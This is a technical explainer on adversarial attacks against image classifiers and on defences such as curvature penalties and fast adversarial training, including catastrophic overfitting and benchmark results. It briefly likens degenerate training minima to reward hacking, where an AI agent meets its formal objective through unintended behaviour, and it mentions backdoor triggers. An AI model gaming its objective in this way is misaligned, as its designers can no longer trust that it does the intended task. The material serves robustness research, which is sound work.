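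The four-value gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.05) has ‖g‖₁ = 0.85. Suppose sᵀHs = −20. A full step of 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.085 on the linear estimate, but curvature subtracts ½ × 0.01 × 20 = 0.1, so the loss falls by 0.015. A step half as long gains 0.0425 and loses 0.025, so the loss rises by 0.0175. The slope after a distance t along s is 0.85 − 20t, which reaches zero at t = 0.0425. A single step of that length raises the loss the most, and any step longer than 0.085 leaves the loss lower than where it started.

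Taking many small steps works better than trying several lengths for a single step, because the attacker recomputes the gradient after each small step and can change direction as well as stop. Suppose all the curvature in the example comes from the first input value, so H₁₁ = −20 and every other entry of H is zero. The first gradient entry then falls from 0.5 to zero once that value has moved by 0.025, while the other three entries stay the same. Ten sign steps of 0.01 move the other three input values to the limit of 0.1. The change in the first value rises to 0.03 and then alternates between 0.02 and 0.03.

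| Attack | Change in loss |
|---|---|
| One sign step of 0.1 | −0.0150 |
| One sign step of 0.05 | +0.0175 |
| One sign step of 0.0425 | +0.0181 |
| Ten sign steps of 0.01 | +0.0410 |
| Best point within the budget | +0.0413 |

Small steps help only to the extent that the gradient changes direction. If all four gradient entries shrank at the same relative rate, they would reach zero together at 0.0425, and ten steps would gain no more than the best single step. If H were zero, ten steps and one step would end at the same corner of the budget.

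### Measuring curvature when the Hessian is zero

Many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which makes them piecewise linear. The input space divides into regions, and within each region the class scores are a linear function of the input. The second derivatives of the scores are therefore zero except on the boundaries between regions, where the gradient jumps. Cross-entropy adds a little curvature because the conversion of scores into probabilities is not linear. But a Hessian computed at one point misses the gradient jumps that can make a long step fail.

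Moosavi-Dezfooli, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, get round this with finite differences. For a direction z, they estimate

Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h

and keep the distance h large enough for the comparison to cross region boundaries. The answer depends on h, which is an advantage here, because an attacker cares about changes on the scale of the budget. The method also avoids building the full matrix, which has over nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. On a standard ResNet-18, they found that only a few directions had large curvature, and that the gradient leaned towards the most curved one. The cosine between the two averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. An attacker who follows the gradient is therefore heading for the part of the surface where the gradient changes fastest.

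Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found the same pattern in the errors of the linear estimate. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the error was much higher for FGSM perturbations than for perturbations with random ±ε entries. Setting some entries of each perturbation to zero reduced the error, even though the max norm stayed the same.

Gradient alignment is the cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, averaged over images and points. If the gradient is constant within the budget, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the best perturbation. If the alignment is near zero, the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the gradient nearby.

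Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead measure the largest gap between the loss and its linear estimate:

γ = maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|

They search for this maximum with 50 gradient steps, so the value they report may be too low.

Gradient alignment measures whether the attacker is stepping in a good direction, while γ measures whether the linear estimate predicts how much the step changes the loss. In logistic regression, the gradient for a given label always points in the same direction, so alignment is exactly 1, but γ is still above zero because the loss curves.

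The measures also differ in how they treat scale. Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies γ and the Hessian by ten but leaves the alignment unchanged. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) object to the plain Hessian for this reason in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. Robust models have small gradients, which shrink the Hessian even if the model is no more linear than before. The paper proposes normalised curvature, which divides the size of the Hessian by the length of the gradient.

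### Surfaces on which FGSM fails

Qin and colleagues prove a simple bound that separates a robust image from one that only resists a weak attack. For every perturbation within the budget,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ ≤ ε‖g‖₁ + γ

The definition of γ also implies that an FGSM step raises the loss by at least ε‖g‖₁ − γ. The table applies both bounds to invented numbers for a two-class classifier. The loss here is the score of the wrong class minus the score of the right class, so the classifier makes an error once the loss exceeds 0. The loss starts at −1.

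| Surface | ε‖g‖₁ | γ | Loss after FGSM | Highest loss the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gradient, nearly linear | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.9 to −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Small gradient, sharply curved | 0.2 | 10 | −10.8 to 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Large gradient, nearly linear | 3 | 0.1 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 2.1 |

If the gradient is small and the surface nearly linear, FGSM fails because no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much, and a longer attack will fail too. If the surface is sharply curved, the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the loss around it, so a failed FGSM step is almost no evidence of robustness. The bound then permits a large rise in the loss, though it doesn't prove that one exists. A nearly linear loss with a large gradient is the easiest to attack, as with the logistic regression model for 3s and 7s.

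Qin and colleagues found sharply curved loss surfaces in networks they had trained against weak attacks. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with one or two PGD steps, γ was around 10. For scale, a rise of 10 in the cross-entropy divides the probability of the correct class by about 22,000. A strong attack reduced these networks' accuracy to zero, and the one-step case is an instance of catastrophic overfitting. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy under the same attack was about 46 per cent.

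A small gradient doesn't guarantee that an image is robust to attack, even on an undefended model. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) attacked a standard ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images with ten steps of PGD. About 25 images survived. Their gradient norm ‖g‖₁ averaged 0.03, compared with 3,021 for the rest. AutoAttack then found damaging perturbations within the budget for all of the surviving images.

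### What adversarial training does to the surface

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a standard ResNet-18 and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Its curvature fell sharply. So did the advantage of using many steps, as its accuracy under attack at 4/255 shows:

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
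| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Before the extra training, an evaluator who used only FGSM would have estimated the network's robust accuracy at 38 per cent, when it was almost zero. Afterwards, the FGSM estimate was within about four percentage points of the 20-step result. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that, paradoxically, the robust network is in one sense easier to attack, because a simple attack works nearly as well as an elaborate one.

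They also argue that lower curvature is a reason for the robustness, using a quadratic model of the loss. Let c be the rise in loss needed for an error, and let ν be the largest curvature in any direction. If the gradient points in that most curved direction, the shortest perturbation that causes an error has Euclidean length

(‖g‖₂/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1)

With c = 1 and a gradient of length 1, this distance is about 1 when ν is close to zero and 0.5 when ν is 4. Doubling the gradient on a surface without curvature also halves the distance. In general, the gradient is not exactly aligned with the most curved direction, so the formula gives only a lower bound. After adversarial training, however, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.90, so the bound should be fairly tight as long as the quadratic model holds.

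Curvature made the attack fail in the four-value example but makes the network easier to fool in this model, because the sign of the curvature is different. Negative curvature along the step makes a long step less effective, although better perturbations may exist in other directions. Positive curvature makes the loss rise faster than the gradient predicts, so a smaller perturbation is enough to cause an error. A standard network can have both kinds of curvature, so it can resist one FGSM step on many images and still be fooled by seven steps of PGD.

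### Training a model to have a smoother loss

If low curvature produces robustness, penalising curvature during training should work without adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with CURE (curvature regularisation), which adds a penalty proportional to

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

to the ordinary loss, where z is the sign direction scaled to length 1. They chose this direction because the gradient tends to point where curvature is high. CURE needs two gradient computations per update, compared with about ten for adversarial training against a strong attack, and they applied it for only 20 epochs to networks that had already had ordinary training.

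The local linearity regulariser (LLR) of Qin and colleagues penalises γ. For each image, it uses a few gradient steps to search for the perturbation δ at which the linear estimate is most wrong. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of each of the two terms in their bound, the estimate's error at δ and |g·δ|.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalise only the gradient at unaltered images. Their penalty, adjusted for pixel scaling, is a multiple of ε‖g‖₁, the linear estimate of how much an FGSM step would raise the loss. The table compares the three methods with adversarial training. The AutoAttack figures for CURE come from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, which Croce and Hein published in 2020.

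| Penalty | Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | CIFAR-10, 8/255, 20-step PGD | 83.1% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| CURE | CIFAR-10, 8/255, AutoAttack | 83.1% | 38.5% | 44.0% |
| LLR | CIFAR-10, 8/255, PGD at every wrong class | 86.3% | 52.8% | 49.8% |
| LLR | ImageNet, 4/255, PGD | 72.7% | 47.0% | 39.7% |
| Gradient norm | ImageNet, 4/255, AutoAttack | 77.8% | 51.6% | 56.1% |

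A network with only ordinary training scores zero in these tests, so all three penalties provide much of the robustness that adversarial training does. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench now scores far higher. CURE's robustness also held up reasonably well under stronger attacks. AutoAttack lowered its reported score by 2.9 points and the adversarially trained network's by 3.0. A smaller CURE network's score fell from 36.3 to 33.7 per cent.

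LLR was the only deterministic model Croce and Hein tested whose reported robust accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. AutoAttack measured it at 52.84 per cent against a reported 52.81, while the other 48 models all scored lower than reported. This is partly because LLR's original evaluation used much more computation than AutoAttack, but the loss surface also seems to have become easier to evaluate. When Qin and colleagues moved from a weaker to a stronger attack on a somewhat smaller network, LLR lost 2.2 points of accuracy and adversarial training lost 5.6. On ImageNet, LLR used two inner steps where adversarial training used 30, which cut training from 36 hours to 7. The advantage disappeared at a perturbation size of 16/255, where both methods kept about 6 per cent robust accuracy and LLR had much lower clean accuracy.

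How LLR compares with adversarial training depends on how well each method is tuned. In one test, Qin and colleagues gave each method two inner steps, and LLR with the γ penalty alone reached 44.5 per cent while adversarial training reached zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later got 48.4 per cent from two-step adversarial training on a smaller network, using sign steps of half the budget and a different learning-rate schedule. Their attack was somewhat weaker, but they judged the difference in attack strength too small to explain the gap.

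The gradient-norm penalty did almost as well as adversarial training at small budgets and took about 63 per cent as long per batch. It trailed by 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 points at 2/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255. The gap grew faster than the budget, as one would expect if the penalty controls the gradient at the image but not the curvature around it.

Its success also depended on the activation function. On a ResNet-50, the penalty gave a robust accuracy of 6.8 per cent with ReLUs and 30.0 per cent with GeLUs, which are smooth. Adversarial training gained only one point from the same change. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, so gradient descent on a penalty that contains it may not work. The ReLU network's clean accuracy supports this, because it fell to 16.9 per cent, which shows that training itself had failed.

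### Does low curvature cause robustness?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude from CURE that adversarial training works mainly by reducing curvature. However, the experiment does not isolate curvature, because CURE penalises the difference between two gradients, and a model can shrink that difference by making both gradients smaller. Smaller gradients protect the model even if curvature stays the same. Srinivas and colleagues designed normalised curvature to avoid confusing the two effects.

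In an experiment closer to a clean test, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network without adversarial examples but with a penalty on poor gradient alignment, which depends only on the directions of the gradients. This did not significantly improve robustness. By contrast, Qin and colleagues penalised γ alone and reached 49.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, only 1.7 points below the full method on the same network.

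These results are compatible, because a low γ restricts the size of the gradient as well as its changes. Cross-entropy can't fall below zero. If the loss is nearly linear across the budget, a step against the gradient lowers it by about ε‖g‖₁, so ε‖g‖₁ can be at most L(x) + γ. Putting this into the bound of Qin and colleagues gives

L(x + δ) ≤ 2L(x) + 2γ

for every perturbation within the budget. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.105, and γ is 0.1. The loss then cannot exceed 0.41 anywhere within the budget, and the probability of the correct class stays above 0.66. Qin and colleagues derive a related limit on the gradient from a quadratic approximation. Good alignment implies nothing of the sort, as the logistic regression model shows, with an alignment of exactly 1 and an error rate of 99 per cent under attack.

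Low curvature therefore causes robustness if the cross-entropy stays close to its linear estimate over the whole budget and the model classifies the image confidently to begin with. It is not enough for the gradient to keep its direction. Penalising the gradient directly also helps in practice. On ImageNet, adding the |g·δ| term to the γ penalty raised robust accuracy from 41.3 to 47.0 per cent.

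Other evidence counts against reducing curvature as far as possible. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks are most robust when the largest second derivative of the activation function is between 4 and 10. Its explanation for the upper limit concerns curvature with respect to the weights. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also reached 35.0 per cent on ImageNet with a penalty that encourages the model to concentrate its gradients on the edges of objects in the image. The penalty targets neither curvature nor gradient size, although training may have smoothed the loss as a side effect.

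### Flatness in the weights

Under some conditions, the flatness of the loss over the weights also limits how fast the loss can change with the input. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) proves one such link, showing that stochastic gradient descent's tendency to favour weights where the loss is less curved also reduces curvature in the input. The paper uses this result to stabilise attributions, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a decision, rather than to protect the decisions themselves.

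*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss itself. It divides the network into a feature extractor φ and a final weight matrix w, which turns the features φ(x) into class scores. A perturbed image has slightly different features, and because the scores are the product wφ(x), this difference has the same effect as a suitable small change in w. If the loss is flat with respect to w, it must also be stable under small changes to the image.

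Their measure of sharpness, κ, is the product of three quantities: the squared size of w, the squared length of the features, and the sum of p(1 − p) over the predicted class probabilities p. For a network at a minimum of its training loss, a perturbation of Euclidean length ρ raises the loss by at most

ρ²K²κ/(2r²) + ρ³kmK⁶/(24r³)

K limits how fast the features can change with the input, r is the smallest length of a feature vector, k is the number of classes, and m is the number of features. Making the network flatter shrinks only the first term. Even when κ is zero, the bound keeps the rise below a tolerance τ only up to a distance of (r/K²)(24τ/km)^(1/3). Doubling K cuts that distance to a quarter of its length. Walter and colleagues do not intend the bound as a practical guarantee.

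They tested the limit by multiplying w by factors from 0.25 to 50 without retraining. Large factors make the model more confident and flatten the loss surface around a typical image. Along the path of a weak attack, the flattened network's loss stayed almost constant, then rose sharply at what they call a take-off point. Apart from the effect of any bias terms, multiplying w scales all class scores by the same factor. This doesn't change which score is largest, so the same perturbations fool the network before and after. Scaling w can therefore flatten the loss around an image without making the classifier more robust.

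A stronger attack, with ten PGD steps at 8/255, went beyond the take-off point. Sharpness rose, peaked near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero while the loss remained high, so the attack had ended at a flat maximum. Sharpness fell because the p(1 − p) terms shrink as the model becomes confident, even in the wrong class. With two classes, they add up to 0.5 when the model is undecided and to 0.002 when it gives one class a probability of 0.999.

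## Why can training on one-step attacks produce a model that only looks robust?

Adversarial training with FGSM takes little compute, but it is risky because the attack relies on a single gradient of the model being trained. A weight update can lower the loss on attacked images by removing damaging perturbations, or by changing the gradient so that the attack misses the ones that remain.

### Two minima of one objective

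One-step adversarial training replaces the inner maximum of the min-max problem with the output of FGSM:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y) ]

The weights θ affect both the loss and the attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) show in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a sufficiently flexible network can therefore minimise this objective in two different ways. It can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss. Or its loss can curve so sharply near the data that the gradient points to a weak perturbation while much stronger ones remain within the budget. They call this second solution a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

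Suppose an image has a single value and the budget is 0.1. The loss is 0.1 at the original value. As the value increases, the loss rises slightly, then falls to 0.05 at the upper limit. As the value decreases, the loss dips slightly, then climbs to 5 at the lower limit. The slope at the original value is positive, so FGSM steps to the upper limit and the training loss is 0.05. The worst loss within the budget, 5, does not enter the objective, so no update corrects it.

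### Evidence from ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this failure in an Inception v3 network from earlier work by Kurakin and others. It was trained with a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, with budgets of up to 16/256. Kurakin and others had found that the network resisted one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Since multi-step perturbations rarely transferred, they concluded that the network should also withstand attackers who could not read its gradients. Tramèr and colleagues trained an Inception ResNet v2 in the same way and attacked both networks at 16/256. The table gives error rates, which include the mistakes each network makes without an attack.

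| Attack | Standard Inception v3 | One-step-trained Inception v3 | One-step-trained Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| One step, own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |

The white-box one-step attack adds only 4.6 percentage points to the trained Inception v3's ordinary error rate, while perturbations from Inception v4 add 14.3. An attacker who can read the target's weights can also use a surrogate, so the lower white-box figure reflects a poor search for damaging perturbations. Perturbations computed on the trained network were also less harmful to other networks. They caused a 31.1 per cent error rate on Inception v4, compared with 39.2 per cent for perturbations from the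 standard Inception v3. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that training had weakened the attack itself, as well as teaching the network to resist one kind of perturbation.

To get away from the distorted gradient at the image, they devised an attack called R+FGSM. It first moves every value by α in a random direction and then takes a sign step of ε − α, using the gradient at the new point:

x′ = x + α · sign(random Gaussian noise)

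x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

In the one-value example with α = 0.05, a random step downwards passes the dip to a point where the gradient points towards the lower limit, so the second step reaches the loss of 5. After a random step upwards, the second step returns to the original value, so the attack works half the time. On the trained Inception v3, the least-likely-class version of this attack caused more errors than two gradient steps did, although it computes only one gradient. For the first step, a random direction was therefore more effective than the network's gradient at the original image. On Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps still did slightly better.

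The Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks had a larger average gradient norm than the standard network, at 0.17 against 0.10, so a flat loss does not explain why one-step attacks failed on it. Instead, its gradient gave a worse direction for the attack. The average cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, and the loss after a one-step attack fell from 19 to 7 per cent of the loss after an iterative attack.

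### Training on other networks' perturbations

Adding the random step to the training attack did not remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on R+FGSM examples. It correctly classified more than 90 per cent of such examples, but only 18.0 per cent of examples made with 20-step PGD.

Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, computes some of the training perturbations on other networks whose weights stay fixed, so updates to the network being trained can't weaken those perturbations. For each batch, the method randomly picks either the network being trained or one of two or three pre-trained networks, computes one-step perturbations on it, and replaces half the images with the perturbed versions.

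The researchers tested the result with 20 transfer attacks computed on networks that had played no part in training. With two fixed networks, the highest error rate from any of these attacks fell from 40.8 to 34.0 per cent for Inception v3 and from 34.5 to 27.0 per cent for Inception ResNet v2. The error rate on unaltered images rose by 1.6 and 0.4 points. The gradients also became more informative, which strengthened the white-box one-step attack and raised the error rate under it to 30.0 and 26.0 per cent. On Inception v3, this attack now reached 13 per cent of the iterative attack's loss, up from 7, and two gradient steps again did better than a random step followed by one gradient step. White-box attacks with several steps or a random start succeeded about as often as before, so the networks were hardly safer from an attacker who could use their gradients.

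The Inception ResNet v2 won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences against adversarial attacks, scoring 95.3 per cent on deliberately easy images. In an April 2020 update, Tramèr and colleagues report that the best transfer attack by then reduced its accuracy to 22 per cent at a perturbation size of 16/255. In their own earlier tests, it had kept 73 per cent at almost the same size. Training on perturbations from a few fixed networks had protected it mainly against similar attacks.

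### Catastrophic overfitting

Tramèr and colleagues examined finished networks, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed a ResNet-18 through FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saw it change abruptly from robust to only apparently robust. For about the first 22 epochs, FGSM was a good substitute for PGD, a longer attack, and the average loss under PGD never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5 per cent. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 to 0.0 per cent, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

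Wong, Rice and Kolter had named this collapse catastrophic overfitting earlier in 2020. It differs from robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robust accuracy on test images that also affects multi-step training. When measured only with the training attack, the model's apparent robustness doubled.

Training causes the collapse, since networks start out with well-aligned gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a very wide network with one convolutional layer and random initial weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, and their ResNet-18 started at 0.85.

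### Why a random start helps only up to a budget

Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed starting each training attack from a random point η within the budget:

δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)))

Adding a random start, with the recommended step of α = 1.25ε, made one-step training work on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this only raised the perturbation size at which training fails. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255 and training with the random start up to 9/255, but at 10/255 the robust accuracy was zero. Stopping before the collapse saves some robustness, but at 16/255 it left the random-start model with 22.24 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 30.65 per cent for ten-step training.

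Wong and his co-authors thought that the random start helped by making the perturbations more varied, since FGSM alone produces only perturbations at the corners of the budget. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with ten-step PGD but moved every finished perturbation to a corner. The model reached 50.64 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 50.48 per cent for ordinary PGD, so it did not need the more varied perturbations to become robust.

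They argue instead that a random start shortens the perturbation. Clipping cuts off part of many steps, and for an image with d values the average Euclidean length is at most

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

For α = 1.25ε this comes to 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for FGSM. At 8/255, perturbations with the random start are therefore about as long as those from a 7/255 FGSM step. Curvature affects shorter steps less. Training with 7/255 FGSM steps and no random start gave 45.35 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255, and training with the random start gave 45.60 per cent. Full FGSM steps gave only 36.35 per cent, even though the researchers stopped all three runs early.

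Length is probably not the whole explanation. By the same formula, a random-start perturbation at 9/255 is about as long as a plain FGSM step at 8/255, yet only the plain step led to collapse. A later method, N-FGSM, fits that explanation even less well. It draws the starting noise from a range wider than the budget and does not clip the result, so its perturbations are longer than those of FGSM. Yet in the tests in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025), it kept 22.50 per cent robust accuracy at 16/255, while plain FGSM and the clipped random start both ended at zero.

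### A collapse caused by one filter

Catastrophic overfitting can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at a perturbation size of 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four 3×3 filters. After the collapse, one filter resembled a Laplace filter, which detects edges and strongly amplifies fine noise. Its weights kept growing, while those of the other filters did not.

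On an unaltered image, this filter's output was mostly negative, so most of the ReLUs that followed it output zero and contributed nothing to the gradient. A little random noise pushed nearly half of the filter's outputs above zero, which switched on the corresponding ReLUs and changed the gradient's direction. When the researchers set the filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. The experiment shows one way a collapse can happen, but they could not find individual filters with this effect in deep networks, so larger models may collapse in other ways.

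### GradAlign, and how much linearity training needs

Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore target the alignment itself. Their method, GradAlign, trains on FGSM examples and adds a multiple of this penalty to the loss:

E [ 1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) ]

where η is a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10 it prevented collapse at every budget up to 16/255, and also at 24/255 and 32/255. Training for 200 epochs did not bring the collapse back. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at large budgets, and the penalty prevented that too. Since the penalty alone does little for robustness, its contribution is to keep the FGSM examples strong. The cost is that training has to differentiate through the input gradients, which makes it about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

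FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant across the budget, but it also does so if the gradient's entries change in size and keep their signs. The loss then keeps rising as each input value moves to its limit in the direction of the gradient's sign, which is where the FGSM step puts it. For example, with two input values, the gradient could be (1, 0.1) at the image and (0.1, 1) elsewhere within the budget. The cosine between these gradients is only 0.20, so GradAlign would penalise the model heavily even though FGSM is an exact attack on it.

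Benchmark results also suggest that GradAlign's penalty is stricter than necessary. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty methods under one protocol, and nine other one-step methods ranked above GradAlign on CIFAR-10. One-step training therefore doesn't require this particular penalty, but it may still need some local linearity, since some of those nine methods may smooth the gradients indirectly.

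On ImageNet, it is hard to predict whether plain FGSM training or the random-start version will collapse. At a perturbation size of 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the random-start version lose its robustness after three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not. Mehouachi and Jabari list the opposite result, with 0.08 per cent robust accuracy for plain FGSM and 16.49 per cent for the random start. The experiments used different training set-ups, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that repeating theirs with several random seeds would have taken too much computation.

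### One-step methods since 2020

Many later methods change how training computes the perturbation. *SORA* (2026) describes some that add randomness and others that adapt the step size, for example based on how similar the starting noise is to the gradient. Another common approach adds a loss term that penalises differences between the model's outputs on two versions of an image. Pan and Yao's benchmark includes both approaches. The figures below are averages over three runs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

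| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
| Random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 s |
| LIET (removes label information from the attack's starting point) | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| NuAT (penalises differences between outputs) | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
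| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |

Plain FGSM scores 37.28 per cent rather than zero because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest ten-step PGD accuracy on held-out images, and that checkpoint normally comes from before a collapse. The best one-step methods came within half a point of multi-step training and took roughly 40 per cent as long.

They are less dependable than these averages suggest. On CIFAR-100, NuAT reached only 14.41 per cent, compared with 26.64 per cent for LIET and 26.90 per cent for multi-step training. Another method, ELLE, averaged 32.46 per cent on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points between runs.

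Mehouachi and Jabari take a different approach and change the norm that limits the training attack. They had noticed that collapse occurs under the max norm but not under the Euclidean norm. Their method, lp-FGSM, uses norms in between:

δ = ε · sign(g) · (|g| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

A step with ℓp norm ε follows the gradient g when p = 2 and approaches ε · sign(g) as p grows. For the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.05) and ε = 0.1, p = 4 gives (0.091, −0.067, 0.053, −0.042), so inputs with small gradients move less than they would in a sign step. When p was fixed, CIFAR-10 models tended to collapse at p = 32 or above and were less robust at low p. The method therefore chooses p separately for each image, using a lower value when a few entries dominate the gradient.

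To measure this concentration, Mehouachi and Jabari adapt the participation ratio from quantum mechanics, defining it as (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)². It is 1 if a single entry holds the whole gradient, d if all d entries have equal magnitude, and 2.4 in the four-value example. Dividing the ratio by d and taking the square root gives the cosine between g and sign(g), the quantity that critics of the sign step use. The ratio dropped sharply as collapse set in, and the researchers conclude that concentrated gradients combined with the max norm cause collapse. But the drop could also be a symptom of collapse, and the timing alone cannot show which it is. The method's success does not settle the matter either, because a lower p also shortens the step. For a CIFAR-10 image, p = 32 already limits the step's Euclidean length to 78 per cent of the sign step's.

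With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, lp-FGSM kept 42.43 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, N-FGSM kept 41.65 per cent, and plain FGSM training kept 0.00 per cent. Random-start training is listed at 35.77 per cent, but a separate table lists it at 0.00 per cent at the same budget under 50-step PGD, even though that attack is weaker. The two random-start figures must come from different models, which shows how much the result can depend on the run.

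Mehouachi and Jabari also tested their method in Pan and Yao's benchmark, where it reached 46.77 per cent in almost the same time as plain FGSM. Adding a noisy start and a penalty on output differences raised this to 49.62 per cent. The same recipe with an ordinary sign step collapsed in one of three runs. On CIFAR-100, lp-FGSM alone also collapsed late in training with the setting chosen for CIFAR-10. Adapting the norm therefore makes a collapse less likely but does not rule it out.

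You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack unchanged and replace the loss. Write f for the class scores on the unaltered image and f′ for those on the perturbed one. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, with a curvature of at most ½, so

L(f′) ≤ L(f) + (f′ − f)·∇L(f) + ¼‖f′ − f‖²

where the gradient is taken with respect to the scores. It equals the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, so it needs no extra backpropagation. If a perturbation changes the scores of two classes from (2, 0) to (0, 2) and the first class is correct, the actual loss is 2.13 and the bound is 2.60. Training on the bound penalises any large change in the scores, including changes that have not yet caused an error.

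You and Lee report that the bound makes existing one-step methods more robust and the loss smoother. Because the bound can be overly pessimistic late in training, one version gradually shifts back to the ordinary loss. But the inequality holds for whichever perturbation the attack supplies. If the attack finds only a harmless one, f′ is close to f and the bound is also low, so the degenerate minimum remains possible in principle.

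### Searching for the cause in the weights

Other recent explanations concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed model has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) describes both the collapse and backdoor attacks, in which a planted pattern triggers a chosen output, as cases of "trigger overfitting".

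Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in finer detail by repeating plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saving the weights every 100 batches, together with a running average of past weights. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44 to 46 per cent throughout. The only early warning was that the FGSM and PGD directions began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Images classified by the narrowest margins tended to lose robustness first.

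Pan then evaluated the model at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5 per cent along these paths, but where the current weights had collapsed, the model lost 69 to 77 per cent of its robust accuracy. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss, so further training does little to bring them back. This explanation differs from the idea that the model moves to the degenerate minimum because the loss is lower there.

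There are reasons to doubt this account. Accuracy under the training attack rises steeply in a collapse, which should lower the training loss. Pan also trained with label smoothing, which assigns some probability to the wrong classes and keeps the loss well above zero even for perfect predictions. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, a 7.5 per cent change could be a large part of the range the loss can cover. Pan's theory also assumes drift without a persistent direction, an assumption that Pan acknowledges is violated by plain FGSM training, the case measured here.

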